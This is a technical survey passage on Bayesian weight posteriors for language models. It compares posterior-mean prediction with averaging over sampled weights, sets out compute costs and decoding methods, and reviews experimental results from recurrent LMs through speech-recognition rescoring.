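The expected loss can never rise when draws are added. For example, an average of three draws is also the average of the three possible two-draw averages, so Jensen's inequality applies again. *Uphill Roads to Variational Tightness* (2022) studies this property for Monte Carlo estimates in general. Lobacheva and colleagues tested the 1/K rule on image classifiers, using separately trained networks in place of draws. The loss followed a power law from the first network onwards, though it fell slightly more slowly than 1/K. But when they averaged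 the probabilities and then sharpened or flattened the result by a fixed amount, the loss sometimes increased with the number of networks.

### When the mean weights are a good substitute

Jensen's inequality does not cover posterior-mean prediction, because the mean weights are not a random draw. A Taylor expansion around the mean shows how far their prediction is from the average. For independent weights,

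p̄(y) ≈ p(y | μ) + ½ · Σⱼ σⱼ² · ∂²p(y | μ) / ∂θⱼ²

The first-order terms vanish because positive and negative deviations cancel. The remaining gap is half the sum of each weight's variance times the curvature of the prediction with respect to that weight. Predicting with the mean weights therefore works well when the posterior is narrow or the prediction is almost linear in the weights across the posterior.

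The prediction from a single random draw of the weights has a first-order deviation from the average prediction, so it is usually further from that average than the prediction from the mean weights. Halving every σ reduces the extra loss to about a quarter for a single draw and about a sixteenth for the mean weights.

In the running example, suppose the model computes a score z that is linear in the weights and turns it into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to scores of 2.20 and 0. The mean weights give a score of 1.10 and a probability of 0.75, compared with the true average of 0.70. This error loses only 0.006 nats, and averaging about fifteen random draws of the weights would do equally well. The mean weights are too confident here because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1, so averaging the probabilities gives a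 value closer to one half than averaging the scores first.

The approximation can also fail completely. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, and the posterior is split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both settings give 1, but their mean, (0, 0), gives 0. A LoRA adapter's update is also a product, of two matrices B and A, and Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* that infinitely many pairs of factors produce the same update. A single Gaussian normally stays near one of these pairs, so the risk is greatest when people average the weights of separately trained models.

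Because of such cases, a guarantee about randomly drawn weights does not automatically apply to the mean weights. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) extends such a guarantee to the mean weights by adding a penalty for the gap between the two. The proof requires limits on the loss's slope and curvature.

Two studies of fine-tuned models compared the mean weights with a model average. Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Averaged over ten training runs, the results were:

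| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.45% | 15.7% | 0.87 |
| Posterior mean | 80.97% | 11.2% | 0.67 |
| Average of 8 draws | 80.97% | 9.5% | 0.61 |

Using the mean weights gave most of the improvement and required no extra computation per prediction. Eight draws improved calibration further but left accuracy unchanged. With four draws or fewer, accuracy could be lower than with the mean weights, as expected from the expansion.

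Doyle and colleagues got a different result with Llama 2 7B. Their posterior has one noise level for each direction of the adapter, and they compared the mean weights with an average of ten draws. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the ECE was 29.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 30.7% with the posterior mean and 17.5% with ten draws, so the whole improvement came from sampling. Accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point between the mean and the ten-draw average on all six of their tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ten draws reduced the ECE from 9.7% to 6.9%, but ordinary fine-tuning had only 3.2%. The two studies differ in optimiser, posterior and task, so it is unclear why the mean weights helped in only one of them.

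### Measuring disagreement takes at least two draws

With one set of weights, whether the mean or a random draw, the estimated mutual information between word and weights is always zero. In the running example, using the mean weights loses only 0.006 nats, which matters little to a user who needs only the probability of the next word. But the user cannot tell from that prediction whether the training data were enough to determine the probability.

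Using only a few draws also underestimates disagreement. In the example, two draws have an even chance of being the same setting, which would give an estimate of zero, so the expected estimate is 0.051 nats, half the true value of 0.102. In general, K draws miss about 1/K of the disagreement on average, so eight draws capture roughly seven eighths of it.

Malinin and Gales show a case in which entropy alone was misleading. They trained ten English–German translation models from different random starts and gave them French or German sentences, which the models had not been trained to translate. The models often copied the input word for word with high confidence, so the entropy of their averaged prediction was usually lower on these sentences than on English ones. Entropy was higher for a random French sentence than for a random English one only 27% of the time, and for a random German sentence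 41% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models still disagreed with one another, so reverse mutual information, which measures that disagreement, was higher for the French sentence 80% of the time and for the German sentence 89% of the time.

Total uncertainty, however, worked better than any measure of disagreement for finding poor translations of ordinary English sentences. A sentence can be hard to translate even when all the networks agree.

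### One draw per text, or one average per word

When a model generates text, there are two ways to average over the weights. A per-token average combines the K predictions at each word, picks a word, and gives it to all K networks as context. A per-sequence average combines the probabilities that each network gives to the whole text:

per token: Πₜ E_q[ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, θ) ]

per sequence: E_q[ Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, θ) ]

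Only the per-sequence average keeps the same weights for every word. It can also be written word by word, but then each draw counts in proportion to the probability it gave to the words so far, rather than equally.

Suppose two draws keep giving the next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A per-sequence average starts by giving each draw half the weight. After one word the shares are 0.64 and 0.36, so the average probability of the next word is 0.76, instead of the 0.70 from a per-token average, which weights the draws equally at every word. After ten words the first draw has 99.7% of the weight. A per-sequence average over a long text can thus depend almost entirely on one draw.

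Sampling from the per-sequence average nevertheless takes little compute. A program draws one set of weights, generates the whole text with it, and draws a new set for the next text. Sampling from the per-token average requires either running all K networks at every word or redrawing the weights before each word.

To avoid repeating work, a Transformer stores intermediate results for earlier words. These results depend on the weights, so after each redraw the program has to recompute them for the entire context. Otherwise, the prediction mixes results from different draws and corresponds to no single setting of the weights.

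Per-token averaging can still give better output. Malinin and Gales compared the two methods on their ten translation models and six speech recognisers. They used beam search, which extends several promising candidates word by word. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Single network | Per-sequence average | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
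| English–French, BLEU | 45.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Clear speech, word errors | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Difficult speech, word errors | 14.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

Malinin and Gales suggest that per-token averaging does better with beam search because both work one token at a time. Most of the gain came from using more than one network. The networks were trained separately, and such networks usually differ more than networks whose weights are drawn from one Gaussian.

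In per-sequence averaging, a program picks one of K models at random and samples a whole answer from it. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of a correct answer is then the mean accuracy of the K models. If five models are each right 60% of the time, for example, the program is too. Sampling from a posterior can change which answers appear and how often, but raising accuracy above that mean requires a further step that compares the answers or combines the models differently.

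Chan and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of whole texts, which favours answers that are plausible under all the models. In most of their tasks this beat the better of two models or prompts. Unlike a Bayesian model average, the product lets a single model rule out an answer by giving it a probability near zero.

### What K draws cost in an 8-billion-parameter model

For each word of context, every Transformer layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later words. The program stores them in a key-value cache. Sampling different weights for the early layers changes almost every key and value, so K samples need K caches as well as K passes through the network.

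Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, 32 layers, and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers in each layer. Each word takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers in the cache, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a context of 8,000 words takes 1.05 gigabytes. A pass through the network needs about two arithmetic operations per weight, so generating each word takes about 16 billion operations, not counting attention to earlier words.

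With a vocabulary of 128,000 and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, the final matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every word, has 524 million weights. For eight draws, the costs are:

| What varies between draws | Operations per word | Caches | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one set of weights) | 16 billion | 1.05 GB | 16 GB |
| All weights | 128 billion | 8.4 GB | 128 GB |
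| A LoRA adapter with 4.5 million weights | 128 billion | 8.4 GB | 16.1 GB |
| The output matrix only | 23 billion | 1.05 GB | 23 GB |

Sampling only an adapter solves the problem of storing the weights, because all draws share the frozen model and each adapter needs 9 megabytes. Each draw still needs its own pass and cache, since the adapters change the hidden vectors throughout the network.

The time per word depends on memory speed as well as the operation count, because a GPU generating text for one user spends much of its time reading weights from memory. At 3,000 gigabytes per second, reading 16 gigabytes takes about 5 milliseconds, and reading eight complete sets takes about 43. With adapters, the GPU can read the shared weights once and apply them to all eight draws together. The extra draws may then add little delay if the GPU has spare capacity, although that capacity could otherwise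 serve other users.

When the prompt is long, sampling the weights takes much more computation than ordinary repeated sampling. Suppose a user needs eight 500-word answers to an 8,000-word prompt. With one set of weights, the model processes the prompt once and reuses the cache for all eight answers, which takes about 190 trillion operations in total. With eight sets of weights, it has to process the prompt eight times, and the total is about 1,090 trillion, or 5.7 times as many.

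Sampling only the output matrix avoids nearly all of this. Every draw shares the same final hidden vector, so one pass and one cache are enough, and each further draw adds only one matrix multiplication. Eight draws take about 1.5 times the work of a single prediction instead of eight times. Storing all eight matrices takes 8.4 gigabytes, but this does not grow with the context, and all users can share the matrices. If the random weights are in the last Transformer layer instead, each draw also needs its own 33-megabyte cache for that layer, a thirty-second of the full cache.

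Sampling only the last layer saves computation by treating the weights of all earlier layers as certain. If those layers map an unfamiliar sentence to the same hidden vector as a familiar one, each sampled output matrix will give the same prediction for both, so the predictions will vary no more across samples for the unfamiliar sentence than for the familiar one. Other methods avoid sampling by approximating the average prediction in a single pass.

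### Choosing among texts from several draws

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is one way to compare complete answers. A program generates a set of candidate texts, scores each by its average similarity to the others, and returns the one with the highest score. A translation that resembles many other candidates therefore scores higher than an unusual one, even if the model gave the unusual one a higher probability.

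In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) added uncertainty about the weights by generating the candidates from different draws of them. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has 2.5 billion parameters, by training an adapter of about 0.9 million weights. They used the IVON optimiser to learn an independent Gaussian for each adapter weight.

For most tasks, one method generated 40 candidates from the mean weights, and the other generated ten from each of four draws of the weights. Both methods therefore made 1,600 comparisons among 40 texts. Another version used four separately trained adapters instead of the draws. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a text shares with a reference, and higher is better for both measures.

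| Task | Ordinary training | Posterior mean | Four draws | Four training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 19.93 | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Turkish–English, BLEU | 14.75 | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 33.63 | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| Dialogue summaries, ROUGE-1 | 46.47 | 46.17 | 46.40 | 46.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-1 | 67.88 | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |

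Four draws beat the mean weights on every task, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The comparison with ordinary training is mixed, since ordinary training was slightly better on both kinds of summary. Ordinary training also scored higher on an automatic check of whether the news summaries agreed with their articles, with 27.5 compared with 26.1 for the four draws and 23.6 for the mean weights.

Sampling the weights did not slow decoding. Each candidate came from one fixed draw of the weights, so the program never had to run four networks for the same word. On the restaurant task, decoding took 5,880 seconds with four draws and 6,226 seconds with the mean weights.

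Daheim and colleagues reduced the variance of the learned posterior by a factor of 100 before generating text from the fine-tuned model, because this gave better results. They therefore sampled each weight with a tenth of its learned standard deviation. The experiment shows that small variations around the mean can improve the choice of text, but it is weak evidence that the learned standard deviations were right.

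Results were also less favourable for Transformers trained from scratch. On English–German translation with randomly sampled candidates, the mean weights scored 24.30 BLEU and four draws of the weights scored 24.31 with the same number of comparisons. With beam search, the scores were 27.53 and 27.52. Four separate training runs raised the beam-search score to 28.99 but took four times as much training.

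Daheim and colleagues found larger gains when the models' outputs were more diverse. Models sampled from one Gaussian produced more diverse outputs after fine-tuning than after training from scratch, which is consistent with the difference between the two experiments' results. For the models trained from scratch, widening the Gaussian increased diversity and could improve the results.

The same similarity scores can help decide when not to answer. If the candidates' average similarity is low, the program can pass the question to a person. With randomly sampled candidates, this worked well even for the mean weights, and using several models improved it. With beam search, the score from the mean weights failed completely, perhaps because beam search returns near-copies of the same text. Scores from several models, each with its own candidates, worked much better.

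### Many models from small offsets

In *Many Minds from One Model*, Yang and Zhang (2025) wanted to get varied answers from an existing model without training a posterior. Their method adds a vector of random Gaussian offsets after each normalisation layer; these layers rescale the hidden vectors throughout a Transformer. The method draws new offsets for each response and keeps them fixed until the response ends.

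The user chooses the width of the Gaussian rather than learning it from data. Yang and Zhang therefore describe the method as inspired by Bayesian methods and do not claim that it computes a posterior. Disagreement between draws mostly reflects the chosen width, so it is not a measure of what the training data left undetermined.

They tested whether keeping the draw fixed matters, using the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 46.4% when the offsets stayed fixed for the whole response and 40.2% when they were redrawn at every word, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both cases. Redrawing also lowered the average similarity between consecutive reasoning steps from 0.58 to 0.42. These results support using one draw per text, but they cover only one model and one noise level.

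On MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, Yang and Zhang counted a question as solved if at least one of K answers was correct. The method did about as well as ordinary sampling with one answer and better as K increased. Variety alone can raise this measure, since sixteen random guesses at a question with ten options would include the correct one 81% of the time. But the improvement probably came from different draws making different mistakes, because merely making the answers more random should also have lowered accuracy at K = 1, and it did not. A user would still need a way to identify the correct answer among the K.

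Reinforcement learning provides such a check during training when answers can be verified automatically. Yang and Zhang generated 16 answers to each mathematics problem, rewarded the correct ones and updated an adapter, using 400 problems in total. Training learns little from a problem if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, so more varied answers can provide a stronger signal. These are the average accuracies on three mathematics tests after training:

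| Model | Ordinary sampling | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 37.4% |

All four models improved, by 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The experiments did not measure calibration, so they do not show whether the offsets make a model's probabilities more trustworthy.

Yang and Zhang report that one draw takes under 1 megabyte of memory, whereas dropout on a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 14 gigabytes, because it would have to store a mask for every weight to keep a draw fixed. In the 8-billion-parameter layout above, the 65 normalisation layers have 4,096 offsets each, which take about half a megabyte in total. But the offsets change the hidden vectors from the first layer on, so every draw still has to process the prompt again and keep its own key-value cache, which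 takes 1.05 gigabytes for 8,000 words.

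## Did posteriors improve recurrent language models?

Posteriors lowered the perplexity of recurrent language models, but mostly by limiting overfitting, and the experiments gave little evidence of better calibration. The main studies date from 2015 to 2018 and used networks with tens of millions of weights at most. Transformers trained on far more text have since replaced these networks. Because the networks were small, researchers could average as many as 1,000 draws of the weights.

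A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that summarises the words so far. It computes each new state from the previous state and the next word, using the same weights at every step. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds gates that control what the state keeps. The usual test was the Penn Treebank, a corpus with about 930,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000.

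A network with 20 million weights easily overfits so little text, so results depended heavily on regularisation, meaning any change to training that limits overfitting. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) provided the common baseline. It used dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. It applied dropout only to connections between layers. Earlier researchers had found that noise in the recurrent connections grew from word to word and hurt learning.

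### Dropout as an approximate posterior

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, interpret dropout as drawing weights from an approximate posterior. Dropping a unit is equivalent to zeroing the row of weights that carries its output. The approximate posterior for each row is a mixture of two very narrow Gaussians, one centred on zero and the other on the row's learned values. The dropout rate is the probability of the Gaussian centred on zero. Training with random masks then maximises a variational bound, and the KL penalty becomes approximately ordinary weight decay.

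The model must use one draw of the weights for a whole sequence, so the same units must stay off at every word. Gal and Ghahramani therefore keep the dropout mask fixed across the sequence and apply dropout to the recurrent connections as well. They also drop entire words from the input, so in "the dog and the cat" a mask removes both occurrences of "the" or neither.

For prediction, a user can switch dropout off and use the mean weights, or keep dropping units at random and average the results, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. These are the test perplexities for two network sizes, each with two layers:

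| Training and prediction | 650 units per layer | 1,500 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, stopped early | 121.7 | 127.4 |
| Dropout between layers only | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Fixed masks, mean weights | 79.7 | 75.2 |
| Fixed masks, 1,000 draws | 78.6 | 73.4 |

The mean weights alone gave most of the improvement over the older dropout. Averaging over 1,000 draws lowered perplexity by another 1.1 points for the smaller network and 1.8 for the larger one. Training was slower because this version used separate masks for each gate. The smaller network processed 2,700 words per second, compared with 5,500 for the baseline. Sharing one mask between the gates raised the speed to 4,700 words per second, with a perplexity of 79.0 after averaging.

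The comparison was not entirely fair to the baseline. A reviewer for NIPS, which accepted *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), objected that the new method used tuned weight decay while the old one used none. Another reviewer asked how the network would do with the same masks but ordinary deterministic training.

Later tuning also reduced the advantage of fixed masks. In *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), Melis, Blundell and colleagues trained a 24-million-weight LSTM and got a perplexity of 56.0 with fixed masks and 56.9 with a new mask at every word. Gal and Ghahramani had found a difference of about 15 points. Melis and colleagues also showed that the variational derivation works with new masks if the model has a separate set of weights for each word.

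Dropout has a more basic problem as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The user normally sets the dropout rate in advance, so the distribution over weights does not narrow as data accumulate. With a dropout rate of one half, a weight with a learned value of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 whether the model has trained on a thousand words or a billion. Gal and Ghahramani did not test the uncertainty estimates of their language models and left this to future work.

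### Sampling by adding noise to training

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does without a Gaussian approximation. It turns training itself into a sampler by adding noise to every update:

θ ← θ − η · ∇U(θ) + √(2η) · ξ

Here U(θ) is the negative log of the product of the prior and the likelihood of the whole training text, η is the step size, and ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise for each weight. The gradient is estimated on a minibatch and scaled up to the full dataset. Without the noise term, this is ordinary gradient descent. The gradient pulls the weights back toward the best fit as the noise pushes them away. With small enough steps and enough time, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

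For a single weight whose posterior is a Gaussian with variance 0.01, the gradient of U is 100 times the weight's distance from the mean. With η = 0.001, each step shrinks that distance by a tenth and adds noise of variance 0.002. The variance v settles where v = 0.81v + 0.002, which gives 0.0105, about 5% too large. Smaller steps reduce this error and the influence of minibatch noise, because the variance of minibatch noise is proportional to η² and that of the added noise is proportional to η.

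Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, trained on the Penn Treebank for 40 epochs, discarded the first four and saved the weights every half epoch, which gave 72 samples from one training run. For a network with 20 million weights at four bytes each, 72 samples take up 5.8 gigabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for one. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, so the choice of which to average matters. Perplexity levelled off with about 20 samples when they were spread evenly over the run, but took 60 when they all came from the end.

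These are the test perplexities when each minibatch continued the text of the previous one:

| Training | 200 units | 650 units | 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 113.45 | 123.14 | 127.68 |
| Dropout | 117.85 | 84.60 | 80.85 |
| Langevin | 108.61 | 121.16 | 131.40 |
| Langevin with dropout | 125.44 | 82.71 | 78.91 |

Langevin sampling was the best method for the smallest network, which needed the least regularisation. In the larger networks, dropout improved perplexity by about 40 points, while Langevin sampling alone barely changed perplexity or made it worse. Gan and colleagues suggest that the sampling injected too little noise. Combining the two methods improved perplexity by about two points over dropout alone.

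They also separated the effect of the noise from that of averaging, using the small network and a different optimiser. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 120.45. The last Langevin sample by itself was slightly worse, at 122.14. Averaging snapshots from ordinary training gave 114.86, and averaging Langevin samples gave 109.44. So about half of the gain came from averaging alone, which doesn't require sampling a posterior. The other half does favour the Bayesian method, because the noise made the snapshots more useful when averaged, though not individually.

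Gan and colleagues timed their method on image captioning, with 34 samples. Training took 20,324 seconds, compared with 12,578 for dropout, and testing took 7,047 seconds, compared with 1,311. Caption perplexity fell from 18.05 to 15.61. They did not measure calibration. Their only evidence about uncertainty was that the sampled networks disagreed on two ambiguous questions from a classification test.

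### Bayes by Backprop through truncated text

Fortunato and colleagues took the baseline network, which had two layers of 650 units, removed the dropout and trained it with Bayes by Backprop, using an independent Gaussian for each weight.

The variational bound for a text requires the same draw of the weights from the first word to the last. It also counts the KL penalty once per weight, although the network reuses each weight at every word. Backpropagating through a whole corpus would take too much memory, so researchers usually cut the text into short pieces. Each piece starts from the final hidden state of the previous one, but the gradient stops at the cut.

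The algorithm draws one set of weights for each minibatch of pieces and uses it for every word in them. With B minibatches and C cuts in each, the loss at each step includes 1/(BC) of the KL penalty.

The next piece of text gets a new sample of the weights, but it starts from a hidden state that the network computed with the previous sample. Over a longer passage, the network therefore does not use a single setting of the weights, and the algorithm only approximates the bound for the full text.

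The prior was a mixture of two Gaussians around zero, one wide and one very narrow, which allows some large weights while holding the rest close to zero. After training, Fortunato and colleagues ranked the weights by the size of each one's mean relative to its standard deviation. Setting the lowest 80% to zero had little effect on validation perplexity. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for a network of this size, in which the KL penalty was too large for a better fit to the data to offset it for every weight.

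### Posterior sharpening

The learned Gaussian is the same for every minibatch. Fortunato and colleagues' second method, posterior sharpening, shifts it towards weights that suit the text at hand:

1. Draw weights φ from the usual Gaussian.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on the current minibatch.
3. Draw the final weights θ from a narrow Gaussian around φ − ηg, with standard deviation 0.02. Training learns a separate step size η for each weight.
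4. Compute the loss with θ and update μ, σ and η.

The shift uses the words that the network must predict, so the loss includes a further KL penalty to account for the extra information. For each weight, this penalty is (ηg)² / (2 × 0.02²). Moving a weight by 0.02 adds 0.5 nats, and moving it by 0.002 adds 0.005. The shift lowers the loss when it improves the log-likelihood by more than the penalty.

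Sharpened predictions use the true next words, even on the test set. Fortunato and colleagues therefore included the penalty in the reported loss, which makes their perplexity an upper bound. Sharpening sped up early learning, with a perplexity of 227 after one epoch instead of 258.

### What the Penn Treebank results showed

Fortunato and colleagues compared their networks with the published baselines. The last column uses dynamic evaluation, in which the network keeps training on the test text after predicting it.

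| Model | Test perplexity | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without regularisation | 114.5 | – |
| LSTM with dropout | 82.1 | 77.1 |
| Bayesian LSTM, mean weights | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Bayesian LSTM with sharpening | at most 74.8 | at most 69.8 |

The 114.5 in the top row comes from a smaller network with 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfitted without regularisation. In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, the 650-unit network did worse, at 121.7, without dropout. Going from dropout to the Bayesian network reduced the loss by 0.08 nats per word, and sharpening reduced it by another 0.01.

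Training steps ran at 0.7 times the normal speed, or 0.4 times with sharpening, which needs an extra gradient. Fortunato and colleagues describe the implementation as naive, so better code might have narrowed the difference. A Bayesian LSTM also improved image captions, though perplexity fell only from 8.3 to 8.1.

The 75.5 comes from the posterior mean. Drawing more samples for prediction improved the results, but they were not significantly better than those from the mean weights. However, the paper's prediction formula averages the log-probabilities from separate draws, which by Jensen's inequality can never exceed the logarithm of the averaged probability. If the experiment followed this formula, it understated how much averaging the probabilities themselves could improve the results.

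### The reversed-text test

Fortunato and colleagues also proposed a test of uncertainty. They reversed the 80,000-word test set, so that it began "us with here them see not may we". A network trained on normal English should be less certain on this text. The entropy gap measures how much less:

entropy gap = mean entropy per word on reversed text − mean entropy per word on normal text

They expected a better calibrated model to have a larger gap. These were the results:

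| Model and prediction | Entropy gap (nats per word) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian LSTM, 10 draws | about 0.67 |
| Bayesian LSTM, posterior mean | just under 0.65 |
| Dropout LSTM, dropout switched off | below 0.62 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | below 0.58 |

All the networks became less certain on reversed text, the Bayesian one most of all. But nearly all of its increase in uncertainty also appeared with the posterior mean alone, which cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. Averaging predictions over ten draws of the weights added only about 0.02 nats.

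A larger gap does not prove better calibration, because the test does not compare predicted probabilities with the words that occurred. The context-free model from the first section always gives each word its overall frequency. It is calibrated on both normal and reversed text, because reversing the text leaves those frequencies unchanged, but its entropy gap is zero. A model can also widen its gap by becoming overconfident on normal text, which lowers its entropy there.

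The published figures allow a more direct check of calibration. The Bayesian network with mean weights had an entropy of 4.48 nats on the reversed text, and subtracting the entropy gap leaves about 3.83 nats on normal text. If its probabilities were calibrated, its average loss would equal its average entropy, but its perplexity of 75.5 corresponds to a loss of 4.32 nats. The network was as confident as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely words, but it predicted only as well as if there were 75. It was therefore clearly overconfident on normal text, despite having the larger entropy gap.

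On the reversed text, the context-free model has an entropy of 6.33 nats, which would be reasonable for a network that detected that the word order was useless to it. The Bayesian network's entropy is far lower, at 4.48 nats, as Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge. They did not report the loss on the reversed text, which would have shown whether any of that confidence was justified.

### Regularisation or uncertainty?

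The best-known result, the perplexity of 75.5, used a single fixed set of weights for prediction instead of averaging over uncertain weights. The posterior could therefore have helped only by regularising the weights during training.

Other regularisers soon did much better on the same corpus. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, reached 57.3 with a mixture of techniques. The most important was dropping individual recurrent weights during training, and leaving it out worsened the result by up to 11 points. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, mainly tuned known methods with an automatic search. Their LSTM with 10 million weights reached 59.6. Part of the advantage came from sharing the word vectors between input and output, but the model still reached 65.2 without this.

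Neither comparison is a controlled test of the posterior, since the architectures and the amount of tuning differed. Fortunato and colleagues said they wanted to measure the effect on an existing network, not to reach the lowest possible perplexity. Still, the results show that a 2014 dropout baseline left a lot of room for better regularisation. Melis and colleagues (2017) also estimated that random variation between runs was about 0.4 points, and advised treating only differences of about 1.0 as robust. By that standard, the improvement from 75.5 to 74.8 with sharpening is too small to treat as robust.

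Averaging over draws does use the uncertainty in the weights, so its gains might seem easier to credit to the posterior. But an average of several predictions is usually flatter than the separate predictions, and flattening alone can help an overconfident network. Melis and colleagues (2018) tested this by adjusting the softmax temperature, a single number that divides all the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. They chose it on validation text and obtained these test perplexities on the Penn Treebank:

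| Prediction | Temperature 1 | Tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weights, dropout off | 58.6 | 56.0 |
| Average of dropout draws | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Average with 20% less dropout | 55.3 | 55.3 |

The temperature improved predictions from the mean weights slightly more than ordinary averaging did, and it required one pass through the network instead of many. Only averaging with a reduced dropout rate did better, by 0.7 points. Averaging also helped on rare words, where flattening the predictions should help. On validation text, it lowered the loss on words with fewer than 20 occurrences from 9.20 to 8.97 nats, but raised the loss on the most frequent words from 1.58 to 1.68.

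These results also count against using the entropy gap to measure calibration. Predictions from the mean weights needed flattening, while the averaged predictions were already close to their best temperature. This suggests that Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated than the mean weights, yet it had the smaller entropy gap in Fortunato and colleagues' test. The networks were different, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Flattening would explain the discrepancy if it raised entropy more on normal text than on reversed text, where entropy was already high.

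*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) later tested uncertainty more directly, on text classification. The researchers trained several kinds of LSTM and fine-tuned Transformers on English, Danish and Finnish. The Bayesian LSTM and the LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout were among the weaker models, while an ensemble of separately trained LSTMs did very well. In Ulmer's figures for Finnish part-of-speech tagging, the Bayesian LSTM labelled 27% of the words correctly and the ensemble 81%, although their calibration errors were almost equal, at 0.07 and 0.06. The Bayesian LSTM needed an average of 16 possible labels per word to cover 95% of the probability, compared with 3.5 for the ensemble.

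An accuracy of 27% suggests that the Bayesian network had hardly learned the task, so the result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of training it than about the value of a good posterior. *Beyond Discrete Support in Large-scale Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), from the Oxford research group OATML, likewise describes unstable optimisation as a common problem when applying Bayes by Backprop to large models.

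Ulmer and colleagues also found that more training data sometimes made a model's uncertainty less useful for recognising unfamiliar text. In the individual sentences they examined, total uncertainty mostly followed its aleatoric part, and disagreement between draws of the weights had little influence on it.

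## Which parts of a speech recogniser's language model gain from a posterior, and does one sample suffice?

In speech recognition, a posterior over a small part of the language model slightly reduced errors, while a posterior over all the feed-forward layers of a Transformer made its predictions worse. Drawing the weights once per training step worked about as well as drawing them three or five times. Most of the evidence comes from two studies by a group in Hong Kong. Both used the posterior mean for prediction, so neither shows how many draws prediction needs.

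Xue, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition*, trained Transformers on 34 million words of telephone conversation. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Language Modeling for Speech Recognition*, trained both LSTMs and Transformers on 15 million words, mainly to transcribe meetings.

### Choosing among a recogniser's guesses

A speech recogniser gives each possible transcript an acoustic score, for how well the words match the sound, and a language-model score, for how plausible they are as text. In the meeting experiments, a 3-gram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, helped produce the 20 highest-scoring transcripts of each utterance. The neural language model then rescored these 20, and the recogniser kept the highest-scoring transcript.

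The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On the development recordings it was 26.5% with the 3-gram model and 24.7% with an ordinary LSTM. Always choosing the best of the 20 transcripts would have given 16.8%, so rescoring could not have removed most of the errors.

The LSTM had two layers of 1,024 units, the Transformer had six layers, and both used dropout. The posterior was an independent Gaussian for each weight in the chosen component, and all other weights stayed point estimates. Xue and colleagues (2022) mixed each neural model's probabilities with those of the 3-gram model before measuring anything, so even the results for "single" models below include the 3-gram model.

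### One, three or five draws per training step

To test the number of draws, Xue and colleagues (2022) put a posterior on one component of the first layer in each network. They trained with one draw per step from three random seeds, and with three and five draws from one seed each:

| Model | Draws per training step | Development perplexity | Development word error | Evaluation word error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
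| LSTM, point estimate | – | 60.4 | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| LSTM, posterior | 1 (three seeds) | 49.2, 50.1, 52.7 | 24.3%, 24.3%, 24.5% | 26.9%, 26.9%, 27.0% |
| LSTM, posterior | 3 | 48.3 | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| LSTM, posterior | 5 | 49.5 | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Transformer, point estimate | – | 46.9 | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| Transformer, posterior | 1 (three seeds) | 46.1, 46.2, 46.2 | 24.4% each | 26.8% each |
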